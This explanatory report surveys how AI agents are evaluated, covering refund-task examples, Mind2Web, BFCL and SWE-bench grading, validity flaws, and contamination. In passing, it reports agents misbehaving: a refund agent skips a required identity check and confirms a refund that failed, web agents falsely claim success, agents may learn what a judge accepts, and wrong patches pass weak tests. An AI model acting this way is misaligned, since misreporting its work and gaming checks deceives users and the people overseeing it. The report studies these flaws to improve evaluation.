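# How language-model agents are evaluated, from static benchmarks to end-to-end and process-level methods

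## What an agent evaluation consists of

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it act over several steps. The model writes a request, for instance to search a database, edit a file or click a button. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues from there until it stops. Companies use agents to repair code, operate websites and answer customers. Agent evaluation measures how well such a system does its work, usually by giving it a set of test tasks and reporting the share it completes.

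Testing a language model alone can be fairly simple, since it can involve asking one question and comparing the reply with a known answer. An agent, however, makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next, and its final message may not match what it did. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining a whole car under various driving conditions.

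### A refund request from start to finish

Suppose a shop selling kitchen goods wants to test its support agent. It writes a *task*, a test item with a starting state, an instruction and a criterion of success. In the starting state, the shop's database lists order 4471, a kettle for 40 dollars, as delivered, and the refunds table is empty. The instruction consists of the shop's policy, which requires the agent to check a customer's identity before paying any refund, and a message from a customer who wants a refund for a kettle that arrived broken. The criterion of success is that the refunds table ends up with exactly one entry, 40 dollars for order 4471.

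Two pieces of software surround the model. The *scaffold*, which is part of the agent, gives the model four tools (`verify_identity`, `get_order`, `process_refund` and `send_confirmation`), returns their results and runs the loop. The *evaluation harness*, which is part of the test, fills the database, delivers the customer's message, records everything that happens, does the grading and resets the database afterwards. These terms largely follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic and others also call the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness.

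One attempt at the task is a *trial*. In this one, the model calls `get_order`, which returns the price and delivery status. It then calls `process_refund` for 40 dollars, and the call succeeds. It calls `send_confirmation`, tells the customer that the money is on its way, and stops without ever calling `verify_identity`. The full record of messages, calls and results is the *trajectory*. The *outcome* is the state of the database at the end. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether the reservation exists, even if the agent says it has booked the flight. Because models vary from run to run, evaluators usually run several trials per task. The measure pass^k is the probability that all k trials succeed.

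A score from such a test reflects both the model and the scaffold. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, criticise most current benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks) for not separating the two, so nobody can tell which of them produced an improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failure may also reflect an ambiguous task or a broken harness rather than a lack of ability. If the shop's scaffold cut off the result of `get_order` before the line with the price, the model might refund the wrong amount, and the report would show only a failed trial.

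### Three scores for one trial

*Static evaluation* compares a model's answers or single actions with stored ones, in an environment that does not respond. The shop stores a *reference path*: check identity, look up the order, pay the refund, confirm. The harness gives the model the recorded conversation up to one of these steps, and the model chooses the next call. After the customer's opening message, the stored call is `verify_identity`, but the model chooses `get_order` and gets no point. For the next item, the harness returns to the recording, in which the identity check has already taken place. If the model picks the stored call at each remaining step, it scores three out of four. Yehudai and colleagues consider this reset the main weakness of static environments, because wrong actions have no consequences and errors cannot compound as they would in real use.

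*End-to-end evaluation* lets the agent act in a working environment and scores only the outcome. For example, an agent asked to refund 40 dollars for order 4471 succeeds if a short query afterward finds one refund of that amount for that order.

*Process-level evaluation* scores what happened within the trajectory. It can test whether the agent followed a rule, such as checking the customer's identity before issuing the refund, which the agent did not do in this trial. It can also count *subgoals*, intermediate conditions on the way to completing the task. If the subgoals are identity confirmed, order found, refund recorded and customer correctly informed, the agent reached three of the four.

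Depending on how it is evaluated, the same behaviour scores 75%, counts as a full success, or breaches policy in a way that would let anyone with an order number trigger a refund. Two further trials make the differences clearer. In one, the agent looks up the order before checking identity, which the policy allows. In the other, it follows the reference path, but the refund call returns an error and the agent sends the confirmation anyway.

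| Trial | Static: stored calls matched | End-to-end: refund exists | Process: identity check before refund | Process: subgoals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without identity check | 3 of 4 | yes | no | 3 of 4 |
| Order looked up first, then identity checked, then refund | 3 of 4 | yes | yes | 4 of 4 |
| Refund call fails, agent confirms anyway | 4 of 4 | no | yes | 2 of 4 |

The careless agent and the careful one have the same static score and the same outcome. The agent that misinformed its customer has a perfect static score because the refund went through in the recording.

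The careful agent lost a point in the static evaluation for a harmless change of order, which is a common complaint about reference paths. Anthropic found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order were too brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers had not anticipated, and it advises grading the result in most cases. Its sample evaluation of a refund task still lists `verify_identity` as a required call, alongside a check that the refund went through. This is consistent with the advice, because many paths satisfy the rule "identity before refund", while a stored sequence allows only one. The hard part is deciding which steps are truly mandatory.

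*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how often trials scored as successes contained a breach. It tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and multiplied the benchmark's score for each trial, 1 or 0, by six further scores of 1 or 0, so a trial counted as a success only if it passed every check. Four of the added checks concerned integrity: whether actions followed the policy, whether statements about the policy were true, whether the agent had done what it claimed, and whether it reported data accurately. The other two concerned the customer's stated wishes and questions. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the original successes became failures. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their order.

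Those figures need some care, partly because GPT-5 judged the six checks and was also one of the three models under test. The researchers read all 131 suspect successes in the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them, but this measures false alarms, not how many breaches the judge missed. The multiplication also penalises a misquoted rule as much as an unauthorised payment.

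Severity matters when counting violations, because a long rulebook will produce many of them, whatever their importance. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that agents also broke procedure in trials with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 449 cases, agents sent text and a tool call in the same message, and in 11 they did arithmetic without the required calculator tool. The first violation need not affect the customer, but the second could put a wrong amount on a bill.

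Good procedure does not guarantee a good result, either. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked three agents how many points the Formula 1 drivers older than 28 had scored in a certain race, and marked each trajectory against a checklist of twelve questions. The agent built on GPT-4.1-mini got the highest process score, 97 out of 100, but answered incorrectly because it made a mistake in working out which drivers to include. The agent built on GPT-4.1 answered correctly but scored 84, losing points for adding up the numbers itself when the protocol required a code interpreter. The study covered only 20 tasks, so it shows that a process score and the correctness of an answer can diverge, but provides little evidence of how often they do.

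### Code, language models and people as graders

A *grader* turns an outcome or a trajectory into a score. A few lines of code can grade the refund table. Code is fast and cheap to run, gives the same score every time, and lets a developer trace a wrong score to its cause. It typically errs by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form, and it is little use for judging things like whether the agent explained the refund clearly.

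For those, evaluators often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the trajectory together with written criteria. It can grade free text and tasks with many acceptable answers. It also costs more than code, can give two verdicts on the same text, and needs checking against human grades before anyone relies on it. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. Judging can be expensive. In the Formula 1 example, the GPT-4.1 agent alone accumulated more than 400,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Yehudai and colleagues note that current evaluation software tends to overlook this cost.

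Developers calibrate LLM judges against human graders. People are slow and expensive, they tire, and even experts disagree on open-ended work such as a research report. Anthropic treats this disagreement as a fault in the task, which needs rewriting if two experts working independently reach different verdicts.

One task can have several graders. The shop might use code to check the refund and an LLM judge to grade the tone of the messages, then either require both to pass or require a weighted sum of their scores to reach a threshold. The choice between these two rules can change the success rate even when the agent stays the same.

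### Task validity and outcome validity

An agent evaluation can go wrong because a task is faulty or because the grader misjudges the result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish these problems in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A benchmark has *task validity* when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. It has *outcome validity* when the grader reports success if and only if the agent accomplished the task.

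If the shop adds a request for a refund that its policy forbids, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing will pass. This is a false success caused by a lack of task validity. Zhu and colleagues found this problem in τ-bench, where an agent that returned only empty replies succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The same flaw can cause false failures. Anthropic reports that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. A capable agent could fail by saving the script in another folder.

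A benchmark lacks outcome validity when its check misjudges results. KernelBench tests the ability to write fast routines for graphics processors by comparing their output with that of a correct version on automatically generated inputs. The inputs covered too few cases, so wrong routines passed, which according to Zhu and colleagues overstated the rate of correct routines by 31 percentage points. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, had the opposite problem. Its grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%, but the rounding error explains only part of the increase, because other flaws were also fixed and the model was moved to a less restrictive scaffold.

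Some cases are hard to sort this way. On a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen, but the benchmark counted it as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution better for the user, though an airline might well agree with the failing grade. To apply the definition of outcome validity here, someone must first decide whose goal the task represents.

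Such flaws also occur in popular benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten of them and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

### From fixed questions to trajectories

Early tests of language models used fixed questions. MMLU tested knowledge across academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval required short programs written from a description. From about 2023, benchmarks such as WebArena, which uses working copies of websites, and SWE-bench, which uses real software repositories, began to measure whether the model completed a task. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, describe a further shift from checking the final state to checking intermediate ones, for example through milestones that an agent must pass. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) finds the same movement toward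 subgoals and execution traces. Yehudai and colleagues are more cautious, writing that many benchmarks still rely on coarse end-to-end success and that standard measures for the intermediate steps remain to be developed.

The surveys disagree about which benchmarks are static. Yehudai and colleagues class Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites, as static, while the 2025 survey lists it among the fully dynamic benchmarks. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) counts an evaluation as interactive if the model's actions influence what it encounters later. By that test, predicting the next click in a recording is static, even if the recording was made on a real website.

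None of these approaches has replaced the earlier ones. Static tests are still used as a baseline because, as Mohammadi and colleagues note, they are cheaper and simpler to run and maintain. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) also treats them as useful reference points that are easy to compare across models. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) rated 15 agent benchmarks on six aspects of behaviour and concluded that each isolates one part of it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a repair works, but not whether the agent asked for clarification when the request was ambiguous. They also argue that outcome benchmarks are still needed alongside collections of labelled trajectories. The ratings are their own judgments, but the software that developers use also mixes methods. Of eight evaluation frameworks that Yehudai and colleagues compare, seven can grade individual steps and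 three can grade whole trajectories. There is no settled standard for combining the methods. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments by 31 March 2026 on draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

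## Mind2Web, from recorded web pages to live sites

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is a static test for web agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel by clicking and typing in a browser. It contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, and Yehudai and colleagues still describe it as the most widely used offline environment for web agents. Members of the same research group at Ohio State University later moved the test to live websites and got quite different results.

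### How a web session becomes a test

The researchers chose websites that were popular in the US for travel, shopping, entertainment and other uses. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to propose realistic tasks that stated a goal without listing the steps. The workers then carried out their own tasks in a browser with recording software. At each step, the worker picked an element of the page, such as a button or a text field, and then chose whether to click, type or select an option. The software saved the page at every step, including its code, layout and network traffic. The researchers checked all 2,411 recordings, discarded 61 and removed unnecessary steps from 187 others. The average task takes 7.3 actions.

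Mind2Web tests the model on each step of a recording separately. Suppose the task is to find a hotel in Boston for two adults, and the worker has already typed in the city. The harness gives the model the task, the worker's actions so far and the stored page. The model answers with an element and an operation, such as selecting "2 adults" in the guest menu. The harness compares this answer with what the worker did, then moves on to the worker's next page, whatever the model chose.

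The average page has 1,135 elements, which was too much text for the language models of 2023. Deng and colleagues therefore built an agent called MindAct, in which a small language model shortlists 50 elements and a larger one chooses among them. On new tasks from websites in the training data, the shortlist included the right element for about 89% of steps, and the larger model could not get the other steps right.

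### Why small error rates add up

*Element accuracy* is the share of steps at which the model picks an acceptable element. *Step success* also requires the right operation, with the correct text or option if it needs one. A model that finds the guest menu but wrongly selects "1 adult" gets the element right but fails the step. Deng and colleagues average these figures within each task before averaging across tasks, so long and short tasks count equally. *Whole-task success* is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds.

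If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 90% of steps right would therefore complete only about 43% of eight-step tasks (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To complete 90% of them, it would have to get about 98.7% of steps right.

In 2023, the largest version of MindAct got 52.0% of steps right on websites seen in training, but completed only 5.2% of whole tasks. GPT-4, tested on 50 tasks because of its price, got 36.2% of steps right and completed one task (2.0%).

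The 5.2% whole-task success rate is higher than it would be if steps succeeded independently at the same rate, since 0.52 to the power of 7.3 is less than 1%. One reason is that tasks differ in length and difficulty. If a model gets every step right on one eight-step task and has an 80% chance of getting each step right on another, its average step success is 90% and its expected whole-task success is 58%. With a 90% chance on every step of both tasks, its expected whole-task success would be 43%. Neither rate can therefore be calculated from the other without knowing how the errors are spread. The smaller, "large" version of MindAct did slightly worse than the biggest one on steps (50.3%) but better on whole tasks (7.1%), although the whole-task difference is about five tasks out of 252 and could be chance.

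### What recorded pages can and cannot test

Recorded pages make a test easy to run and repeat. Every model gets the same page, site outages don't interrupt the test, and no one has to undo real actions such as hotel bookings. The test also isolates one skill, choosing the next action on a given page, so a developer who changes that part of an agent can measure the effect directly.

However, because the harness always returns to the recording, the test can't show whether an agent would recover from a mistake. A task also fails as soon as the model chooses an action that the recording lacks, even if that action would have worked, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to treat equivalent elements on the same page as equal, but missed some. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which tested a web agent on Mind2Web, reports that the grader rejected elements that did the same thing but sat deeper in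 the page's code. The agent also clicked on a text field before typing in it, as most people do, which didn't match the recorded action of typing immediately.

This makes a pass more informative than a failure. A model that matches every recorded step would have completed the task on the site as it was when recorded, at least if nothing unexpected appeared, but a model that misses a step might have completed it too.

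Recordings also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. Agents can still be tested on the stored pages, but some of the web those pages record no longer exists. In *PERSONATRAIL*, a newer benchmark for web agents, Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) replay recorded paths on the real sites before each round of evaluation. If a replay fails, a language model checks whether the task can still be done another way, and tasks that fail both checks are dropped. This keeps the tasks valid, but two rounds may not contain the same tasks.

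Deng and colleagues, *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) and *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) all report a "step success rate" on Mind2Web's stored pages, but their scores don't belong in one ranking because the test setups differ. *Why Generate a Click?* gives the model up to 64 candidate elements and ensures that the right one is among them. Its main results leave out 372 steps, about 6% of the total, where the right element could not be shown. MindAct's shortlist was not guaranteed to include the right element. *Beyond Self-Reflection* tests an agent that builds up a memory of earlier tasks, and in its main experiment the agent builds that memory from the same tasks it is tested on. It labels these results "Cross-Task", a term Deng and colleagues used for tasks that the model had not trained on.

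### The same kind of task on live websites

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to test agents on live websites. It has 300 tasks on 136 sites. About two thirds of the tasks come from the original Mind2Web, some of them rewritten, and the rest are new or from a related benchmark. The researchers left out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong protection against bots. One task is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month.

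The agent starts on a given website, is told not to use Google Search, and can take any route to complete the task. The researchers used the number of steps a person needed only to sort the tasks into 83 easy ones (up to 5 steps), 143 medium ones (6 to 10) and 74 hard ones (11 or more). People graded the results because the right answer can change from one day to the next. At least two annotators judged each trajectory from the screenshots and the list of actions, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also built an LLM judge, WebJudge, for developers who can't afford human graders.

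They tested six agents. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four were close together: SeeAct (30.7%), Browser Use (30.0%), Claude Computer Use 3.5 (29.0%) and Agent-E (28.0%). With 300 tasks, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the differences among these four could be due to chance. Still, SeeAct, which the same research group had released in early 2024, scored about as well as the three newer ones.

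These results were far below what the agents' makers had reported on WebVoyager, an easier benchmark that also uses live websites. Browser Use had claimed 89%, according to a blog post by Xue and colleagues, and OpenAI had reported close to 90% for Operator. Agent-E's figure was 73.1%, according to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026).

Part of the gap comes from the tasks. WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and many of its tasks need little navigation. To show this, Xue and colleagues wrote a very simple agent that types a query into Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web. The grading also differed. WebVoyager's LLM judge reads the agent's final message, and it often accepted false claims of success. The tasks, the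 grader and the rules about Google all changed at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the comparison does show that a score near 90% on WebVoyager was no evidence that an agent could do most things people do on the web.

The live trials also showed that Operator often went back to check the task's requirements and fixed filters it had missed or set wrongly. On recorded pages, each of these detours would have counted as a failed step. In its successful trials, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and it worked on some difficult tasks for up to 44 minutes.

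### Scores in 2026

Those agents are now out of date, and reported scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen a lot. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list of published results last updated in April 2026, ranks Browser Use first, at 97%. The newest results are for MolmoWeb 2, a family of web agents with openly available weights. Wiggers (2026) announced it for the research institute Ai2 on 2 December, in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a summary of the announcement, reports a score of 75.3% for the largest version.

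| Agent | Success rate on Online-Mind2Web | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | the company's own LLM judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | not published |
| Navigator (from the company Yutori) | 78.7% | people |
| Navigator | 64.7% | WebJudge |
| MolmoWeb 2, largest version | 75.3% | GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Ai2's comparison | 65.8% | GPT-6 Luna |

The two rows for Navigator differ by 14 points, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller defends Browser Use's decision to build its own judge. The company's agent now writes code to extract data from pages, and a judge that only has screenshots would mistake correct results for invented ones. This is a fair point, but the company also used the judge in the automated process that improved the agent, so some of the improvement may consist of learning what the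 judge accepts. Browser Use has published its results and the judge's verdicts, so others can check them. The 92.8% comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, and Müller points out that OpenAI published neither the judge nor the results for individual tasks.

Developers also disagree about which tasks to count. Müller writes that many companies remove tasks they consider impossible before they report a score. This may explain why Steel.dev lists another agent, which combines Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called Agent Browser Protocol, at 90.53%, while Müller lists it at 86%. No whole number of successes out of 300 gives 90.53%, but 258 out of 285 does, and 258 out of 300 is exactly 86%, so someone probably left out 15 tasks. Both scores are more than 20 points above the 65.8% in Ai2's comparison for the same underlying model.

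Independent measurements are scarce. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents under shared conditions, found a best score of 42.3%, for SeeAct with GPT-5. But its models date from August 2025 or earlier, and the team has paused adding new ones, according to a notice on its results page, *Online Mind2Web*. Agents have clearly become much better at these tasks, but there is no good way to tell whether the best ones fail 3% of them or 20%.

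Even a reliable 97% would not show that an agent reports truthfully to its user or can handle harder tasks. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State, which maintains the benchmark, tells developers not to show the judge the agent's final message, since it may contain false claims. This makes the grading more reliable, but an agent can then pass while telling its user something untrue. *EVIDENT* (2026) examined this problem on a sample of 45 Online-Mind2Web tasks. Agents succeeded in about 43% of cases by the usual standard, and in about 35% when they also had to visit the pages with the relevant evidence and say only what those pages supported. Scores can also be much lower on harder tasks. Steel.dev lists GPT-5.4 at 6.5% on ClawBench, which consists of 153 everyday tasks on live platforms, such as purchases, appointments and job applications.

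### The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard

Static evaluation is also common for tool calls. The best-known example is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL. The original version gives the model a request and descriptions of the available functions, and the model has to write the correct call. For the kitchen shop's support agent, an item might pair a request for a 40-dollar refund on order 4471 with the expected call `process_refund(order=4471, amount=40)`.

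*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* compares the two calls using an abstract syntax tree, a representation of code by its structure. The grader breaks the call down into the function's name and its arguments and compares those, so spacing and the order of named arguments don't matter. Comparing the calls as text would be too strict, because a model could put the amount first and still be right. The grader doesn't have to run the function, so the method can cover thousands of functions. The benchmark also includes requests for which none of the functions is suitable and the model should make no call.

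This works well for one call, but many requests take several, and the right call then depends on what the earlier ones did. One item in the third version, in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, is about a car journey. The stored solution looks up a postcode, estimates the distance, checks whether the car can get that far, fills the tank, starts the engine and checks the tyre pressure. Filling the tank only makes sense if the fuel won't last, which a grader can't determine from that call alone. The order also doesn't matter for some calls, such as the tyre check.

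The maintainers therefore added multi-turn conversations in the third version, according to their PyPI package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The harness now runs the calls in simulated systems for tasks such as vehicle control, share trading, travel booking and file management, and the grader then checks the state of those systems. According to LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3*, it also checks the path of calls, which is useful because some calls, such as looking up a postcode, don't change the final state. The fourth version added web search and memory. BFCL is no longer purely static, and the added tests are harder than the original ones. The BFCL paper reports that the best models did very well on single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

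### Why static tests are still worth having

Static tests are still worth keeping, first because they can check a single component of an agent. *Why Generate a Click?* describes a small add-on that selects an element on a page directly, so that the model doesn't have to write out its choice as text. Its Mind2Web test measures that choice on about 6,000 recorded steps. The study also ran whole tasks in working environments, because a better choice of element doesn't guarantee that more tasks get done. If element selection improves but task completion doesn't, the developers know that the problem lies elsewhere in the agent.

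Static tests are also good regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to check that nothing has broken. If the kitchen shop rewrites its agent's instructions, it can replay 200 stored conversations and see within minutes whether the model still asks for identification before a refund. The shop should store every acceptable next call and replace conversations when its policy changes.

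Finally, static tests are much cheaper to grade than live ones. For Online-Mind2Web, Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers human grading of all 300 trajectories for $3,500, plus the cost of running the agent, with results in a few days. That is affordable for a new release but not for every small change, and a team that edits its agent several times a day needs a test it can run after each edit.

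## SWE-bench and the grading of code by running tests

Software is easier to grade than most web tasks because a grader can run it. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, gives an agent a real software project and a report of a bug or missing feature. The agent edits the code, and the evaluation harness grades the result end to end by running the project's tests.

### How a repaired bug becomes a task

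*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. Users report problems with a project as *issues*, and programmers submit solutions as *pull requests*, sets of changes that the project's maintainers can accept, or *merge*. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each fix, and dropped every pull request where no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

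Each task has two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and pass once someone has resolved the issue. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both before and after the fix, and show whether the agent has broken something that used to work. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It produces a *patch*, which lists the lines to add and remove. The harness applies the patch and counts the task as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

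OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. According to the error message, the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. An agent might find the function, reproduce the crash, change the faulty lines and try the input again. The fail-to-pass test then calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1), so a patch that only suppressed the error would fail.

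Unlike in Mind2Web, the agent can solve the task in any way that works. However, the new test checks only one input, so a patch that hard-coded the right answer for this formula would also pass, even if `kernS` still crashed on similar formulas.

Software suits this method because a fix can be hard to find but easy to check. The projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines of code, of which the original fix changes about 33. A well-run software project also already has tests, written over years by people who know the project, whereas a kitchen shop testing its refund agent has to write its own checks.

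### What SWE-bench Verified was meant to repair

Many of the original tasks were unfair to the agent. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The test required a warning with an exact wording that the agent had no way to know, because the programmers had settled on it while discussing the pull request.

OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to remove such tasks. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them, with three developers on each task, and discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Overall, 68.3% failed the review. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. It also helped build a new harness that runs each task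 in a container, an isolated copy of the required software, because faulty installations had made some correct patches fail.

GPT-4o, using a scaffold called Agentless, resolved 33.2% of the tasks in Verified, compared with 16% in the original benchmark. Some of this increase came from Verified having an easier mix of tasks. But OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

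The review focused on whether the tests might reject correct solutions. Developers could use a free-text field to mention tests that were too easy to pass, but OpenAI did not have them rate this for every task. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, points to this gap and cites later work that found 77% of the tasks in Verified have tests that accept at least one incorrect patch.

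### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The scores below for late 2024 and late 2025 come from two studies of the public leaderboard, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The latest score comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes a repaired version of a successor benchmark.

| Date | Benchmark | Model and scaffold | Tasks resolved |
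|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 with a simple file search | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o with Agentless | 33.2% |
| December 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55.0% |
| December 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Doubao-Seed-Code with TRAE | 78.8% |
| October 2026 | SWE-bench Pro V2 | Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 99.4% |

The progress is real, but these scores aren't directly comparable. Claude 2 wrote a patch from files chosen by a search program and couldn't run anything, so it wasn't working as an agent. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the original fix had changed, it resolved 4.8% of the tasks.

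Scaffolds made a large difference to scores in the early years. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The effect now seems much smaller. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each, and the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

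Even one organisation's scores for the same benchmark may not be comparable over time. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, uses 484 of the 500 tasks. Its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists a major upgrade to the scaffold in February 2026. An increase in scores across that date could come from a better model, the new scaffold or both.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting Verified

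OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its own version of the benchmark, in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tasks had tests that were too strict, and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 trials. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. For example, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct patch that used a different name would fail. Another task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, and its tests covered all three even though the agent received the description of only one.

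The 59.4% applies to tasks on which a model had trouble, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks. An agent that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement.

The second problem is *contamination*, which means that the test material was in a model's training data. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later release of the software had added a parameter with that name.

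OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced parts of original fixes almost exactly. Gemini 3 Flash did so, with the correct line numbers, when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 was given the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions had not revealed too much of them. The experiment shows that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

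Over-strict tests lower scores while contamination raises them, and both can affect the same task. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that an equally capable model without that memory would fail. Weak tests also raise scores, because they accept wrong patches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes weak tests from contamination, because a model that has memorised a fix may submit correct code. Adding tests would not reveal that the fix was memorised.

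OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting Verified as well and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI still lists Verified, but labels it "Flawed".

### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench. They ran these on the original fix and on patches that had already passed, and reviewed every case where a patch behaved differently from the fix. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which is the 5.2% that Zhu and colleagues cite as evidence that the benchmark lacks outcome validity. One of these tasks was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both inputs had gaps, so a patch that crashed when only one input had gaps still passed.

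Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for the 26 tasks that make up the 5.2%, and the new tests showed that 92 of those patches were wrong. The program that reads the test results also often made mistakes. After both problems were corrected, 169 patches lost their passing grade and 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard changed position. The scores moved little, but the agents were close enough that small changes affected their order. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and a rival called devlo from 54.2% to 53.6%, which turned first and second place into a tie.

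*SWE-ABS* found a much larger problem by having GPT-5 write tests for parts of the code that the existing tests did not reach. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, and new tests to catch them. The expanded tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%, of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had logic errors and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

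The new tests can be too strict, however. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the added tests depended on details of the original fix. They corrected these before reporting their main results. Even without those tasks, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns against reading 53 out of 500 as the share of valid patches that the tests reject, because that figure counts tasks, not patches.

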